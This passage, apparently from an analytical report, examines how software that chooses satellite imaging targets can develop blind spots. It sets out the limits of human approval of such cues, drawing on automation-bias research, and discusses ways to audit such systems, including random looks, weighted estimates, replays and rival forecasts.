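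Software that only exploits, always choosing the place with the highest hit rate so far, can get stuck after very few looks. Suppose East harbour is active on 60% of days and West on 30%, and the satellite starts with one look at each. There is a 12% chance that East happens to be empty and West happens to be active. East then has a hit rate of zero, while West's rate can fall but never reach zero, so the software will never look at East again. It will find activity about 30 times in every 100 looks, when it could have found it about 60 times by watching East.

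Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, proved when software of this kind can get stuck. It can happen if there is a "decoy", a false description of the world that agrees with the truth about one inferior place and makes that place look best. In this example, "West 30%, East 10%" is a decoy. However many times the satellite photographs West, the results fit the decoy as well as they fit the truth, and only a look at East could tell the two apart.

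Sometimes other knowledge rules out every decoy. If analysts know that a ferry is always in either East or West, a 30% rate at West means a 70% rate at East, so the software can discover its mistake without looking at East. Slivkins and colleagues find that software that only exploits fails in most of the standard problems they examine, although its chance of getting permanently stuck may be very small. Their main proof covers problems with finitely many possible descriptions and assumes that the true rates do not change.

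Exploitation does better when there are many similar places and little time. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) explains that exploitation then leads to some exploration by itself. If a site disappoints, an untested or better-looking one replaces it at the top of the list, and with hundreds of candidates the software will probably find a good one soon. This is a reasonable argument for exploitation when a satellite must find any one active smuggling harbour by Friday. It is less convincing if the commander needs to know which of the harbours are active, because the software can find one good site while its estimates for many others are still wrong.

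Rangers who protect wildlife face a similar choice between known poaching areas and parts of the park they rarely visit. In *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, Xu, Bondi and colleagues (2020) built a simulator from real poaching data and tested patrols that relied only on past records. With 100 possible targets and enough rangers for 10, these patrols needed about six years of records to identify the 10 most important targets accurately. The researchers then designed software that directs patrols to explore as they collect data, and report that it did much better than earlier methods on data from Cambodia.

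Their software scores each place by its past rate plus an allowance for uncertainty, which shrinks as patrols visit the place more often. In a basic version of the formula, the allowance after t looks in total, n of them at the place in question, is

√(3 ln t ÷ 2n)

Suppose North has 27 sightings in 90 looks and South has 2 in 10. North's rate is 0.30 and its allowance is 0.28, which add up to a score of 0.58. South's rate is 0.20, but its allowance is 0.83, so it scores 1.03 and gets the next look. The score is used for ranking and isn't a probability, so it can exceed 1. As South gets more looks, its allowance falls, and the satellite returns to North if sightings really are rarer in South. The rangers' software also uses results from one place to improve its estimates for similar places.

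Exploration can reduce what is found in the short term. Xu, Bondi and colleagues warn that poachers kill animals while the software is learning, and that park managers may abandon it if early patrols go badly. Suppose a satellite operator has 100 looks a day and sets aside 5 for exploration. If ordinary looks find activity 40% of the time and exploratory ones only 5%, the operator loses about two finds a day. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the exploratory looks would replace the lowest-ranked ordinary ones. If the operator picks the exploratory places at random, the results can also help an auditor measure what the model misses.

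### Targets that respond to being watched

So far the harbours have been as busy on days with a satellite overhead as on days without one. But people who want to avoid attention may change their behaviour, as the Indian test crews did before 1998. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), a survey of research on protecting places from attack, says that such changes make the usual bandit models unsuitable for poaching. One common type assumes that the poaching rate at each place stays the same. Another allows the rates to change arbitrarily from day to day, which is too pessimistic because poaching tends to change gradually in response to patrols.

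Some field evidence of such responses comes from *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021), which analysed seven years of ranger patrols in Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. Rangers were less likely to detect illegal activity in areas they had patrolled more in the past, after allowing for how much they were patrolling at the time, and more likely to detect it where they had patrolled neighbouring areas more. The researchers interpret the first result as deterrence and the second as displacement, meaning that some poachers moved to neighbouring areas.

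These data cover only the poaching that rangers detected. Rangers mostly found snares, and earlier patrols may have reduced later detections partly by removing them. Snare removal would not as easily explain the increase next to heavily patrolled areas, so the evidence for displacement is harder to dismiss. A satellite cannot remove a snare or arrest anyone, so it may affect behaviour much less, and people can react only if they know or suspect that it is observing them.

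When targets adapt, even a careful count of sightings per look can give the wrong overall trend. Suppose ten smuggling boats use two coves, five in each, and a satellite regularly photographs only the first. If three crews notice and move to the second cove, the average number of boats in each image falls from five to two. A report based on those images would show a 60% decline, although all ten boats are still working.

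A model trained on the same images would lower its forecast for the first cove and might send the satellite elsewhere, after which the crews could return. Rangers may welcome a similar departure by poachers, because it can protect the animals in that area. But an analyst trying to count the boats would get the wrong total. Wide-area images of both coves would show that the number had not changed, unless the crews had found a way to avoid those too.

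## What a human check can and cannot catch

A satellite operator could try to catch these gaps and loops by having a person approve every cue. Suppose a collection manager receives a list of the day's proposed looks each morning, and no satellite acts on it until the manager agrees. If the software has been proposing too few looks at South harbour, the manager can correct that.

This argument depends on four premises:

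1. The manager sees the alternatives, including the places that the software passed over.
2. The manager has the time and information to judge between them.
3. The manager is willing to disagree with the software.
4. The manager can change what the satellite does.

The manager will correct a mistake only if all four premises hold for it. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the manager would correct about 41% of the software's mistakes (0.8⁴). If one premise never holds for some kind of mistake, the manager will never correct that kind.

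### Seeing the alternatives

A list of selected targets does not satisfy the first premise. In the four-port example, the manager would receive a list with only D and A on it. The manager could consider whether either port is worth a look, but could not compare them with B and C.

Such a list does let the manager catch bad picks. If the software proposes a field where dozens of trucks have suddenly arrived, the manager can reject it because she knows that a music festival starts there on Friday. People often know things that no sensor has recorded, which is a good reason to keep them involved.

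*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. People make an error of commission when they act on the machine's bad advice, and an error of omission when they fail to act because it gave no alert. A manager with a list of selected targets can prevent errors of commission, such as photographing the festival, but the list doesn't help with errors of omission because it leaves out whatever wasn't selected.

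Adding the next ten candidates to the list helps only a little, because a place that the model scores at 0.02 will not be among them, and a place that nobody has entered into the system has no score. A map of recent coverage, like the one Lundahl's staff made in 1962, is more useful because it includes the whole area, though it cannot show whether anything in the gaps matters.

### Time and information

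If the software proposes 10,000 tasks a day and reviewers spend 30 seconds on each, the review takes about 83 hours. That would fill more than ten eight-hour shifts without breaks.

The NRO's new constellation handles fewer daily tasks than this. Its reported 400,000 collections in 2025 come to about 1,100 a day, which one person could check in about nine hours at 30 seconds each. At five minutes each, checking them would take 91 hours. The agency could therefore have someone glance at every task, but a careful review would need a sizeable staff.

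These figures cover only the selected tasks. If the manager also considered nine rejected candidates for every selected one, the 10,000 tasks would become 100,000 cases, which would take 833 hours even at 30 seconds each. Showing the manager more alternatives therefore leaves less time to judge each one. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, warn that too many options and too much information can cause decision fatigue. People may then hand both the work and their sense of responsibility for it to the machine.

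Time pressure does not always make people accept more bad advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, sometimes under time pressure. The question was whether each sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These harmful switches made up about 7% of assessments, with or without time pressure.

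The experts' estimates seemed further off under time pressure, but approval is a yes-or-no decision, so only the 7% figure has a clear equivalent in tasking. The researchers also discarded part of their data and relied on simple descriptive statistics, so the experiment is weak evidence that hurrying is harmless.

A manager can read a place name and a score in thirty seconds, but also needs to know what the score means. *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems* (Hart, 2020) describes how people can come to misread a system's output. Suppose a sensor highlights unusual objects, an analyst reports one, and a commander orders an airstrike on it. If this happens often enough, people may start to treat the sensor as a threat detector, although it still detects only what is unusual. Hart, a US Air Force major, presents this as plausible but did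 not measure it.

Hart also points out that analysts who work further from the original data are less likely to notice false information. For example, someone might post a fake video of a convoy, and software that reads public posts might cue a satellite to image the road. A manager who sees only "convoy, 0.8" cannot tell that the video is fake.

### Noticing what a cue leaves out

A manager has to notice that something is wrong before disagreeing with the software. Experiments on visual search show that a cue can make noticing harder.

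Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested 16 people, half of them Army personnel (*Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, 1998). Each sat in a small room with hilly terrain projected on the walls and searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow, displayed as if on a helmet visor, pointed to every tank and half the mines, but never to a soldier. In 10% of the trials, a nuclear device also appeared close to a tank or a soldier. No arrow pointed to the device, but the researchers had told everyone that finding it took priority and had made it stand out more than the other targets.

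People found the device 72% of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53% of the time when it was near a cued tank. But the cueing arrows helped people find cued mines much faster than uncued ones, and about as accurately.

The arrow may not explain the whole gap, because tanks and soldiers look different. Each trial also ended when the person reported one object, so anyone who followed the arrow to a tank could not go on to find the device, whereas an analyst with a photograph can keep looking.

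In a later experiment, described in Yeh and Wickens's *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted a drone and searched for camouflaged targets. The cues were either always right or right 75% of the time. The cues again helped people find expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones, but both effects were weaker when the cues were less reliable.

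This suggests that better software can make people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a supporting review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

More recent evidence on missed targets is weaker. In *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, Warden (2024) ran three experiments using a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and virtual reality. People searched more efficiently with cues and tended to follow cues that were wrong, but they showed only a trend towards missing an uncued high-priority target.

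Radiologists face a similar problem in breast screening. Software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and the radiologist decides whether they are abnormal (*Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*). Fewer than 1% of screening cases are cancers, so the radiologist, like an analyst watching quiet harbours, mostly sees nothing of interest. *The message matters* summarises earlier experiments in which mammogram readers missed fewer cancers when the software marked them. But when the software failed to mark a cancer, they missed it more often than they would have without the software.

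The software can still be worth using. Suppose analysts working alone miss 25 of every 100 ships in a set of images. With software that marks 80 of the ships, they miss 4 of those and 10 of the 20 unmarked ones. The total falls from 25 misses to 14, but the chance of missing an unmarked ship doubles from 25% to 50%. A smuggler who knows how to avoid being marked is therefore more likely to be missed when analysts use the software.

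These experiments are most relevant to an analyst who examines an image on which software has marked some objects. A ship the software failed to mark is still in the picture, so the analyst could find it by looking harder. A manager who approves a list of ports cannot find a missing port by studying the list, so the experiments may understate the problem of omissions in tasking.

### Accepting bad advice

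Estimates of how often people accept a machine's bad advice vary widely. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The researchers simulated the AI, and users of a real product would probably not tolerate its error rate of 12 in 40.

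Kahn and colleagues found a much smaller effect among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets saw pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide, from the shape of the wings and tail, whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They usually then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries, who took the same test in 2022.

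On the easier pictures, the cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

The paper also reports that the cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, but the number of trials suggests that this figure includes cases in which a cadet had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to change. If so, many of the supposed rejections were agreement. The 236 cadets had five easier pictures each, and about 44% of all trials had AI advice, which makes about 519 trials with advice on those pictures. The paper analyses 516, nearly all of them.

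Cadets changed their answers more often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training (8.5% of trials) than when they heard that testing and training were still under way (4.6%). This is sensible if the description is true. But if a supplier calls its software "tested" after a poor test, managers may check its choices less carefully than they should.

The cadet experiment is the closest of these to imagery analysis, but matching an aircraft to a guide is much simpler than deciding where to point a satellite. The experiment's design also could not test errors of omission.

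Professionals may be less prone to automation bias than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result, and the evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. But the radiologists in the mammography experiment showed it on a familiar task, so expertise is not a reliable defence.

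Medical researchers are cautious about applying such results even to another kind of scan. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that the experiments on mammograms, chest X-rays and tissue samples are only indirect evidence about ultrasound. For satellites, the evidence is even less direct. It supports the claim that a human check can fail in this way, but it does not show how often collection managers would approve a bad cue.

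The design of the approval screen probably matters too. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If a manager can approve a cue with one click but has to write a justification to reject it, more bad cues will probably get through.

A manager who wants to avoid blame will also tend to approve the list. If the manager replaces port A with port C and C turns out to be empty, the image shows that the look was wasted. But if the manager approves A and misses a ship at C, no image shows the mistake.

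### Changing what the satellite does

A manager who can only reject targets cannot directly choose what replaces them. In the port example, if the manager rejects A, the scheduler replaces it with B, which has the next highest score. To get C photographed, the manager has to reject two of the three ports ranked above it. If 10,000 looks were available, the manager would have to reject 500 targets to reach the one ranked 10,500th, ignoring limits on which satellite can reach which place. To correct an omission, the manager needs to be able to add a target directly.

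The change also has to come in time. The commercial operator that Dhingra and colleagues queried needed at least seven hours' notice for an order, so a manager who objected an hour before the satellite passed could not have ordered a different image from it.

A person on the loop has even less chance to intervene. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), such a person cannot be expected to step in before an automated system makes an error. They may be able to switch the system off or change how it behaves, which engineers call an outer control loop. They can therefore stop the software from continuing to neglect South, but they cannot recover the photograph it has already missed.

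Even a successful correction may last only a day, because the software will produce the same ranking the next morning unless it records why the manager added South and takes that reason into account. Otherwise, the manager will have to object again.

### "Manual processes" at the NRO

In December 2025 the NRO's deputy director, Major General Povak, appeared to reject human checks altogether. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported him as saying that, with so many more satellites and customers and so much more data, the time for "people in the loop, on the loop, doing manual processes" had passed. The headline of Mesch's *NRO deputy* (2025), in the trade publication Inside Defense, was that the days of humans in the loop "are over", with no mention of manual processes.

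The missing words change the meaning. With them included, Povak may have meant only that people would stop doing routine jobs by hand, such as working out which satellite should take which picture. The context supports this reading, because he was describing automation in scheduling, satellite control and fault response.

But the narrower reading is not conclusive, because approving tasks one at a time is itself a manual process, and "on the loop" usually refers to supervision. The remark is therefore fairly good evidence that the NRO does not plan to have people approve every task, but it is little evidence of who will set the priorities or who will be able to stop the system.

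Povak also said the new constellation has cut the time between collecting and distributing data from hours to less than ten minutes, and he expects it to fall to seconds. Once it does, if a new image is the tip for the next look, a five-minute approval could take longer than all the earlier steps combined.

### Five ways to divide the work

People can take part in the choice without approving every task. The table compares five arrangements for a system with 10,000 tasks a day. The workloads are invented to give a sense of scale.

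| Arrangement | What people decide | Example of daily work | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each task | Yes or no to each selected target | 10,000 tasks at 30 seconds: 83 hours | Places not on the list |
| Handle exceptions | Cases that a rule flags | 200 cases at 10 minutes: 33 hours | Mistakes that no rule flags |
| Set priorities and limits | Weights and minimum coverage | Three people for 2 hours: 6 hours | Bad choices within the limits |
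| Reserve looks for analysts | Where to point 100 looks | 100 looks at 10 minutes: 17 hours | Places that analysts also neglect |
| Assign a second team | Which rejected targets deserve a look | 50 cases at 20 minutes: 17 hours | Places that were never candidates |

Approving each task makes most sense when there are few tasks and a bad one is costly, as when CASTT buys a commercial image. Managers could improve this check by writing down where they would look before they open the software's list. They could then discuss any place that is on their list but not the software's. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study also answered before they saw any advice, and mostly kept their answers. The study did not compare this with showing the advice first, so the benefit of answering first is plausible but unproven.

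Reviewing only exceptions lets people spend longer on fewer cases, but someone has to decide what counts as an exception. A rule that flags only unusual tasks on the selected list will never flag a neglected port, because the port isn't on that list. Better rules would also flag a site that no satellite has photographed for 30 days, or a low-scoring place that a coastguard has reported. They could also flag sites that narrowly miss selection. In the port example, D loses its place when its probability falls below 2.5%, so a manager might want to see it at 2.4%.

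Chiou and Lee want software to detect when its user has missed a relevant signal and point it out. Their criteria for judging whether a system does this are still preliminary.

Seeing only exceptions may also affect people's judgement. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* discusses AI that sorts mammograms by how likely they are to show cancer. A radiologist who reads the high-risk group sees far more cancers than usual, and may change their threshold for flagging a case without realising it. Similarly, a manager who sees only odd cases may forget what an ordinary harbour looks like. Mixing in some routine cases would help, but the manager would have more to read.

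Reviewers have the most effect for their time when they set priorities and limits, because one decision applies to thousands of looks. For example, a headquarters might require at least one look every 14 days at each of 700 listed sites. That takes 50 looks a day, or 0.5% of the total, and guarantees that South gets photographed even if nobody notices that the model ranks it too low to select.

A mistake in a priority affects thousands of satellite looks, and people find it hard to predict what a new weight will do. Before approving one, they could rerun last week's schedule with it to see which places would have lost coverage. Having people approve priorities suits large, fast systems best, but it cannot protect a site that nobody has listed.

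Reserving some looks for analysts lets them act on a hunch even when the model ranks that place low. If they choose without seeing the ranking, its errors will influence them less. They may still miss the same things as the model, since people can all make the same mistake, as US officials did over Cuba in 1962. Supervisors should not judge these looks by their hit rate, because analysts would then pick safe targets that the software would probably have chosen anyway. Looks at randomly chosen places can show how much the model misses overall, but analysts' looks cannot, because analysts choose places for a reason.

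A second team could argue for the rejected targets. Suppose it examines 50 of them each day and can assign 10 satellite looks. It should be able to do so without the first team's approval, because otherwise its members may stop making requests they expect the first team to refuse, as the CIA's planners did over Cuba.

The nearest medical equivalent is double reading, in which two radiologists examine the same mammogram. Both radiologists see the whole image, but the second team cannot read all 90,000 rejected candidates. If it picks its 50 from the top of the same model's reject list, it will mostly debate candidates that the model narrowly rejected. It would do better to pick them using a different model or different sources, such as local reports. The experiments on cueing do not test this arrangement, so the case for it is based only on reasoning.

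### A British project on what to read and what to collect

A British research project called AiTASHA is developing software to advise intelligence analysts on reading and collection. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, leads the project with several universities. Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research* describes it as a two-year programme worth £1.25 million. Dstl is the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, and the EPSRC is a public body that funds science.

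The software is meant to recommend which existing data a person should review first and which new data would be most useful to collect. Satellite analysts may have to choose between the two. For example, an analyst with 200 unread images of North and none of South could spend the morning reviewing those images or request a new one of South. Software that ranks only existing images would never suggest requesting a new one.

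The researchers say that the software should complement analysts, not replace them, and that it should be "explainable" and "defensible". They also plan to study how people work with the system. According to UKAuthority, an earlier Turing Institute report recommended including analysts in the design and testing of such tools and fitting explanations to the user's expertise. An analyst might need to know that South ranks low because its last image is four months old, while a data scientist might want the model's error rate.

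The announcements describe aims but give no test results. If the screen shows only the top ten recommendations, it will have the same weakness as a list of selected targets. Analysts will have a better chance of catching an omission if they can also search the low-ranked items, see why those items ranked low, and request data that the software did not suggest.

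## How to test a system that chooses its own evidence

In May 2026 Chris Scolese, then director of the NRO, said it was "relatively easy" to verify the AI that his agency uses to task satellites, because testers can run it and check the outcomes. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘explainability’ is a ‘major concern’ for National Reconnaissance Office* reports that he considered AI for analysing and combining sensor data much harder to test. He left office on 10 July (National Reconnaissance Office, 2026), so his successor may disagree.

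In his prepared text, Scolese defined the easy part more narrowly, as verifying through tests that a tasking algorithm meets its requirements and delivers the expected output. He added that proving an AI system has found the best solution "remains difficult".

### The right image and the right target

His narrow claim is reasonable. If an order specifies an image of pier 4 at noon, detailed enough to show a truck, a tester can check whether the returned image matches the order in place, time and detail. Testers can repeat this for thousands of orders, most of them in simulation.

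They can also check whether the software picks the schedule with the highest total score when there are only about ten candidates, because a computer can then try every possible schedule. There are far too many schedules to try when there are thousands of candidates and limits on how fast each satellite can turn.

But the schedule is only the best for the scores the software received. If the forecast wrongly gives South harbour a score near zero, a perfect scheduler will leave it out and still pass every test of this kind. To find out whether the satellite photographed the right target, a tester needs to know what was at the places it did not photograph.

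The NRO has built a test facility called the Ultra Dense Environment from the graphics processors used for AI. Defense Daily's *NRO Created GPU-Based Testing Environment To Validate AI Models, Director Says* (2026) lists satellite tasking among the uses of the models tested there. According to Scolese's text, the agency is doubling the facility's processing capacity this fiscal year. Testers can then run more simulations, but they will still lack real images of anything the satellites did not photograph.

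Military exercises could help more, because the organisers know where they parked every truck. If they park 30 trucks and the satellites find 12, they know that the satellites found 40% and missed 18. A real opponent might hide its trucks better, so the result may not hold outside the exercise. The NRO tries out new systems in realistic training, and its deputy director wants more practice in joint exercises, according to ExecutiveGov's *Povak*. The deputy director did not speak of measuring misses, so this use of exercises is only a possibility.

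### Random looks

Outside an exercise, the most direct way to learn what a model misses is to photograph some of the places it rejected. In a random look, the satellite photographs a place chosen by chance.

In the earlier example, a model picked 100 of 1,000 sites and found 40 active ones, but nobody knew how many of the other 900 were active. Now a computer draws 50 of those 900 by lot, a satellite photographs them, and 2 turn out to be active. Every one of the 900 had a 1 in 18 chance of being in the draw, so each active site in the sample stands for 18:

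estimated active sites = 40 × 1 + 2 × 18 = 76

The 40 sites the model found each have a weight of 1 because the satellite was certain to photograph them. The estimate for the unseen sites is 36, so the model found 40 of an estimated 76 sites, or about 53%.

This method is called inverse probability weighting, because each result's weight is 1 divided by the probability of that look. The probabilities can differ between sites. An operator might draw 30 of the 300 rejected sites with middling scores and 20 of the 600 with low scores. Each active site found would then count as 10 in the first group and 30 in the second, so finding one in each would give an estimate of 40 active sites across the two groups. The operator could also check a larger share of sites where a miss would do the most harm.

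The method fails for any place that had no chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a probability of zero. To cover places that nobody has listed, the operator has to sample from a grid of the whole area and, where possible, from different times of day.

Analysts who examine the images should not know which ones came from random looks. They may search less carefully if they expect to find nothing, and the model would then seem to miss less than it does.

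### How little a small sample settles

With only two finds, the estimate of 53% is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, from a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time, runs from roughly 25% to 90%. The model may therefore be missing anywhere from a tenth to three-quarters of the active sites.

Even if all 50 random looks had found nothing, the model could still be missing many active sites. If about 50 of the 900 sites were active, the model would have found only 44% of all active sites, and a random sample of 50 would still miss all of the remaining ones about one time in 20.

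The operator can narrow the interval by repeating the draw. If 50 random looks a day find an average of 2 active sites a day for 20 days, and the model finds 40 a day over the same period, the interval shrinks to roughly 45% to 60%. That is precise enough to show that the model misses a substantial share, but the operator can't tell from a 20-day average whether the model did well for two weeks and then failed when the smugglers changed their routine.

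Lawyers have a similar problem when software ranks millions of documents by their likely relevance to a case and people read only the top of the list. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes how to draw random samples from both the retrieved and unretrieved documents and estimate the share of relevant documents found, with a confidence interval. Early reviews often used a sample of 2,399 documents, which gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021).

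*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises such talk of margins and says that stating the sample size would be more direct, which is 385 documents for a margin of 5 points and about 2,400 for 2 points. A margin can sound more reassuring than it should. If an auditor estimates that 4% of the 900 rejected sites are active, give or take 2 points, that means 18 to 54 unseen active sites, so the system could have found anywhere from 43% to 69% of all active sites.

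Lawyers can sample the unread documents months later, after someone complains, because the documents still exist, but a satellite operator has to make randomly chosen observations at the time because it can't go back and record what it missed.

### What random looks cost

The 50 random looks replace looks at sites the model ranked higher. If the satellite had photographed the 50 next-ranked sites instead, and 10% of those were active, it would have made 5 finds instead of 2. The operator gives up about 3 finds a day to learn what the model misses. The loss may be greater if one of those 3 was important, and a commander will find that easier to picture than the value of a better estimate.

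The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) makes a similar sacrifice by examining about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, alongside its audits of returns that look suspicious (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). It uses the random audits to estimate how much tax people underpay overall and to train the model that helps to pick suspicious returns. It leaves the results of the targeted audits out of the training, which gives strong protection against feedback loops.

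Henderson and colleagues tested whether one system could do both jobs. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they knew every result, as the whole population. Each simulated year, the software could audit 600 of more than 10,000 returns and then had to estimate the average underpayment across all the returns. They repeated this 20 times for each method, with different subsets of the data.

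| Method | Underpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Typical variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7 points |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points |
| Highest predictions, with about 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5 points |
| Weighted random draw | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0 points |

In the last method, returns with higher predictions were more likely to be selected, and the researchers used inverse probability weighting to calculate the estimate. In the two methods above it, the estimate came from a model.

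Adding the random audits cut the average error from 16.4% to 6.1% and reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference small enough to be chance. The weighted draw was almost exactly right on average, but a single run could easily be off by 30%. Henderson and colleagues still prefer the weighted draw, because many public agencies need an estimate that is not consistently too high or too low. A satellite operator who needs a fairly close figure this week might do better with the third method, though its error could be larger with other data.

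Protecting the random looks may be harder than introducing them. Henderson and colleagues report that the number of random tax audits has been falling and that the IRS is under pressure to cut them further. Critics object that these audits burden honest taxpayers. A collection manager who is short of looks can always name a better use for the next one, so the random share probably needs to be set by a rule that the manager cannot waive alone.

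### Records of rejected candidates

Auditors also need a record of the sites the software considered and rejected. For each site, the record should include the forecast, the site's importance, the model version, the probability of selection, and the reason for rejection. A site may have been rejected because its score was low, because cloud was forecast, or because no satellite could reach it. Changing the model would help only in the first case.

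Such a record needs little storage. With 10,000 selected tasks and 90,000 rejected candidates a day, at 200 characters each, it would grow by about 20 megabytes a day. An auditor could use it to find neglected sites and near misses, but not to learn what was at any of them.

An auditor can use the recorded selection probabilities to estimate how a different policy would have performed. For example, a scheduler might have a 90% chance of sending a satellite to North harbour each day and a 10% chance of sending it to South. Over 200 days, the satellite looks at North 180 times and finds activity 36 times, and looks at South 20 times and finds activity 6 times. Because South had a 10% chance of being chosen each day, each find there is given a weight of 10. A satellite that always looked at South would therefore have made an estimated 60 finds, compared with the scheduler's 42.

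This sample is also small. The interval around the estimate of 60 runs from about 24 to 109, so always looking at South could have been worse.

Greece used this method at its borders in the summer of 2020. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues designed Eva, software that chose which arriving travellers to test for Covid-19, and describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*. Eva mostly picked types of traveller with high estimated infection rates, but it set aside some tests for types whose rates were uncertain. Without those tests, it would soon have had no recent data on many types of traveller, and infections among them could have risen unnoticed.

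Bastani and colleagues then weighted Eva's results to estimate what other policies would have found. In August and September, choosing travellers at random would have caught about 54% as many infected people as Eva did. Policies based on the published figures for each traveller's country of origin would have caught between 69% and 80% as many. These are the developers' own estimates, but producing them did not require using a worse policy at the border.

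The comparison also depended on how scarce the tests were. In October, when fewer travellers arrived, the share tested rose from about 18% to 31%, and random testing would have caught 73% as many infections as Eva. Choosing whom to test matters less when more people can be tested. A trial of satellite software in a quiet week, when the satellites have spare capacity, could therefore make a bad model seem almost as good as a good one.

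### Replaying the past

A replay reruns the choice of targets on old data for which the results are known. The tax experiment was a replay, since the researchers had an audit result for every return, including those that the software did not select. For satellites, the nearest equivalent is an archive of wide-area images, such as Planet's daily pictures of the Earth. A replay could work like this:

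1. Analysts or a detection program mark every site in a year of images as active or quiet on each clear day.
2. The testers set the scheduler to 1 January and give it only the data it would have had then.
3. The scheduler chooses 100 sites for the day, and the testers reveal the results for those sites only.
4. The scheduler updates its forecasts and chooses again, until the year is over.
5. The testers compare its finds with the complete record and calculate the share found.

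Revealing only the chosen results is important because it lets a feedback loop develop as it would in real use. Testers can also rerun the same year, which would be impossible with real satellites. They can try several schedulers, or start one scheduler with slightly different early sightings and see whether it ends up neglecting a different harbour.

A replay can measure only what the archive shows, so it will not count small boats or activity under cloud. If the same detection program labeled both the archive and the forecast model's training data, both sets of labels will miss the same things, and the model will seem better than it is.

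Replay also cannot show how people would have responded to the new scheduler. If the scheduler had photographed South every morning, the crews there might have moved, but in the replay they stay where they were. Replay is therefore most reliable for activity that nobody is trying to hide, such as ordinary port traffic, and least reliable for smuggling.

### Rival forecasts

An operator can also run a second model alongside the first. Both models score every site each morning, and the operator stores their forecasts before any images arrive, but only the first model directs the satellites. The second model requires no extra satellite images, and the operator can see immediately where the two disagree.

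To learn which model is right, the satellite has to photograph some of those places. Suppose the first model gives each of ten harbours a 2% chance of activity and the second gives each a 40% chance. Under the first model, all ten will probably be quiet, while under the second, about four will be active. If the satellite photographs all ten, the chance of finding activity at three or more is less than 1 in 1,000 under the first model and 83% under the second.

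Ten looks can therefore settle a disagreement that 50 random looks might not test. But because the operator chose harbours where the first model was under suspicion, the looks show only how the models compare at those ten harbours, not how much the first model misses overall. They also cannot reveal mistakes that both models make, and shared mistakes are likely if both learned from the same old images. A useful rival would rely on different information, such as reports from fishermen instead of transponder signals.

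### Explanations

Scolese called explainability "a major concern" and said the NRO needs to understand how a model reached its prediction. He described this as an open area of research.

SHAP, a common technique, divides a model's output among its inputs. Raz, Blasch and Chang (2024) recommend it for testing AI that combines data from several sensors, because experts can then compare the explanation with what they know. For a harbour, SHAP might start from the average score of 0.10, subtract 0.05 for the lack of transponder signals and 0.04 for the lack of recent sightings, and add 0.01 for a nearby road, giving a score of 0.02.

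An analyst who sees this explanation may notice that small fishing boats carry no transponders, so a lack of signals from them means very little. That would be a good reason to photograph a few such harbours. But the explanation accounts only for the score, not for what is in the harbour, so a forecast can be wrong even when its explanation is sensible, or right when its explanation is strange.

Raz and colleagues also recommend testing software with unlikely cases. Their example, from Barclay Brown's book *Engineering Intelligent Systems*, is a program trained mostly on green military vehicles that may classify a green school bus as military when shown one. Testers could similarly test tasking by adding an invented harbour, with a busy quay and no transponder signals, to the candidate list and checking whether the scheduler selects it for imaging. This tests the ranking without using a satellite,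 but only for cases that the testers can imagine.

Their most ambitious proposal is to ask what would have happened if the software had assigned a sensor differently. Their example is software that assigns sensors to watch objects in space. A statistical model first uses the sensors' observations to update its estimate of the conditions at the time. It then keeps those conditions fixed, changes the sensor's assignment and predicts the result, such as whether the risk would have been lower.

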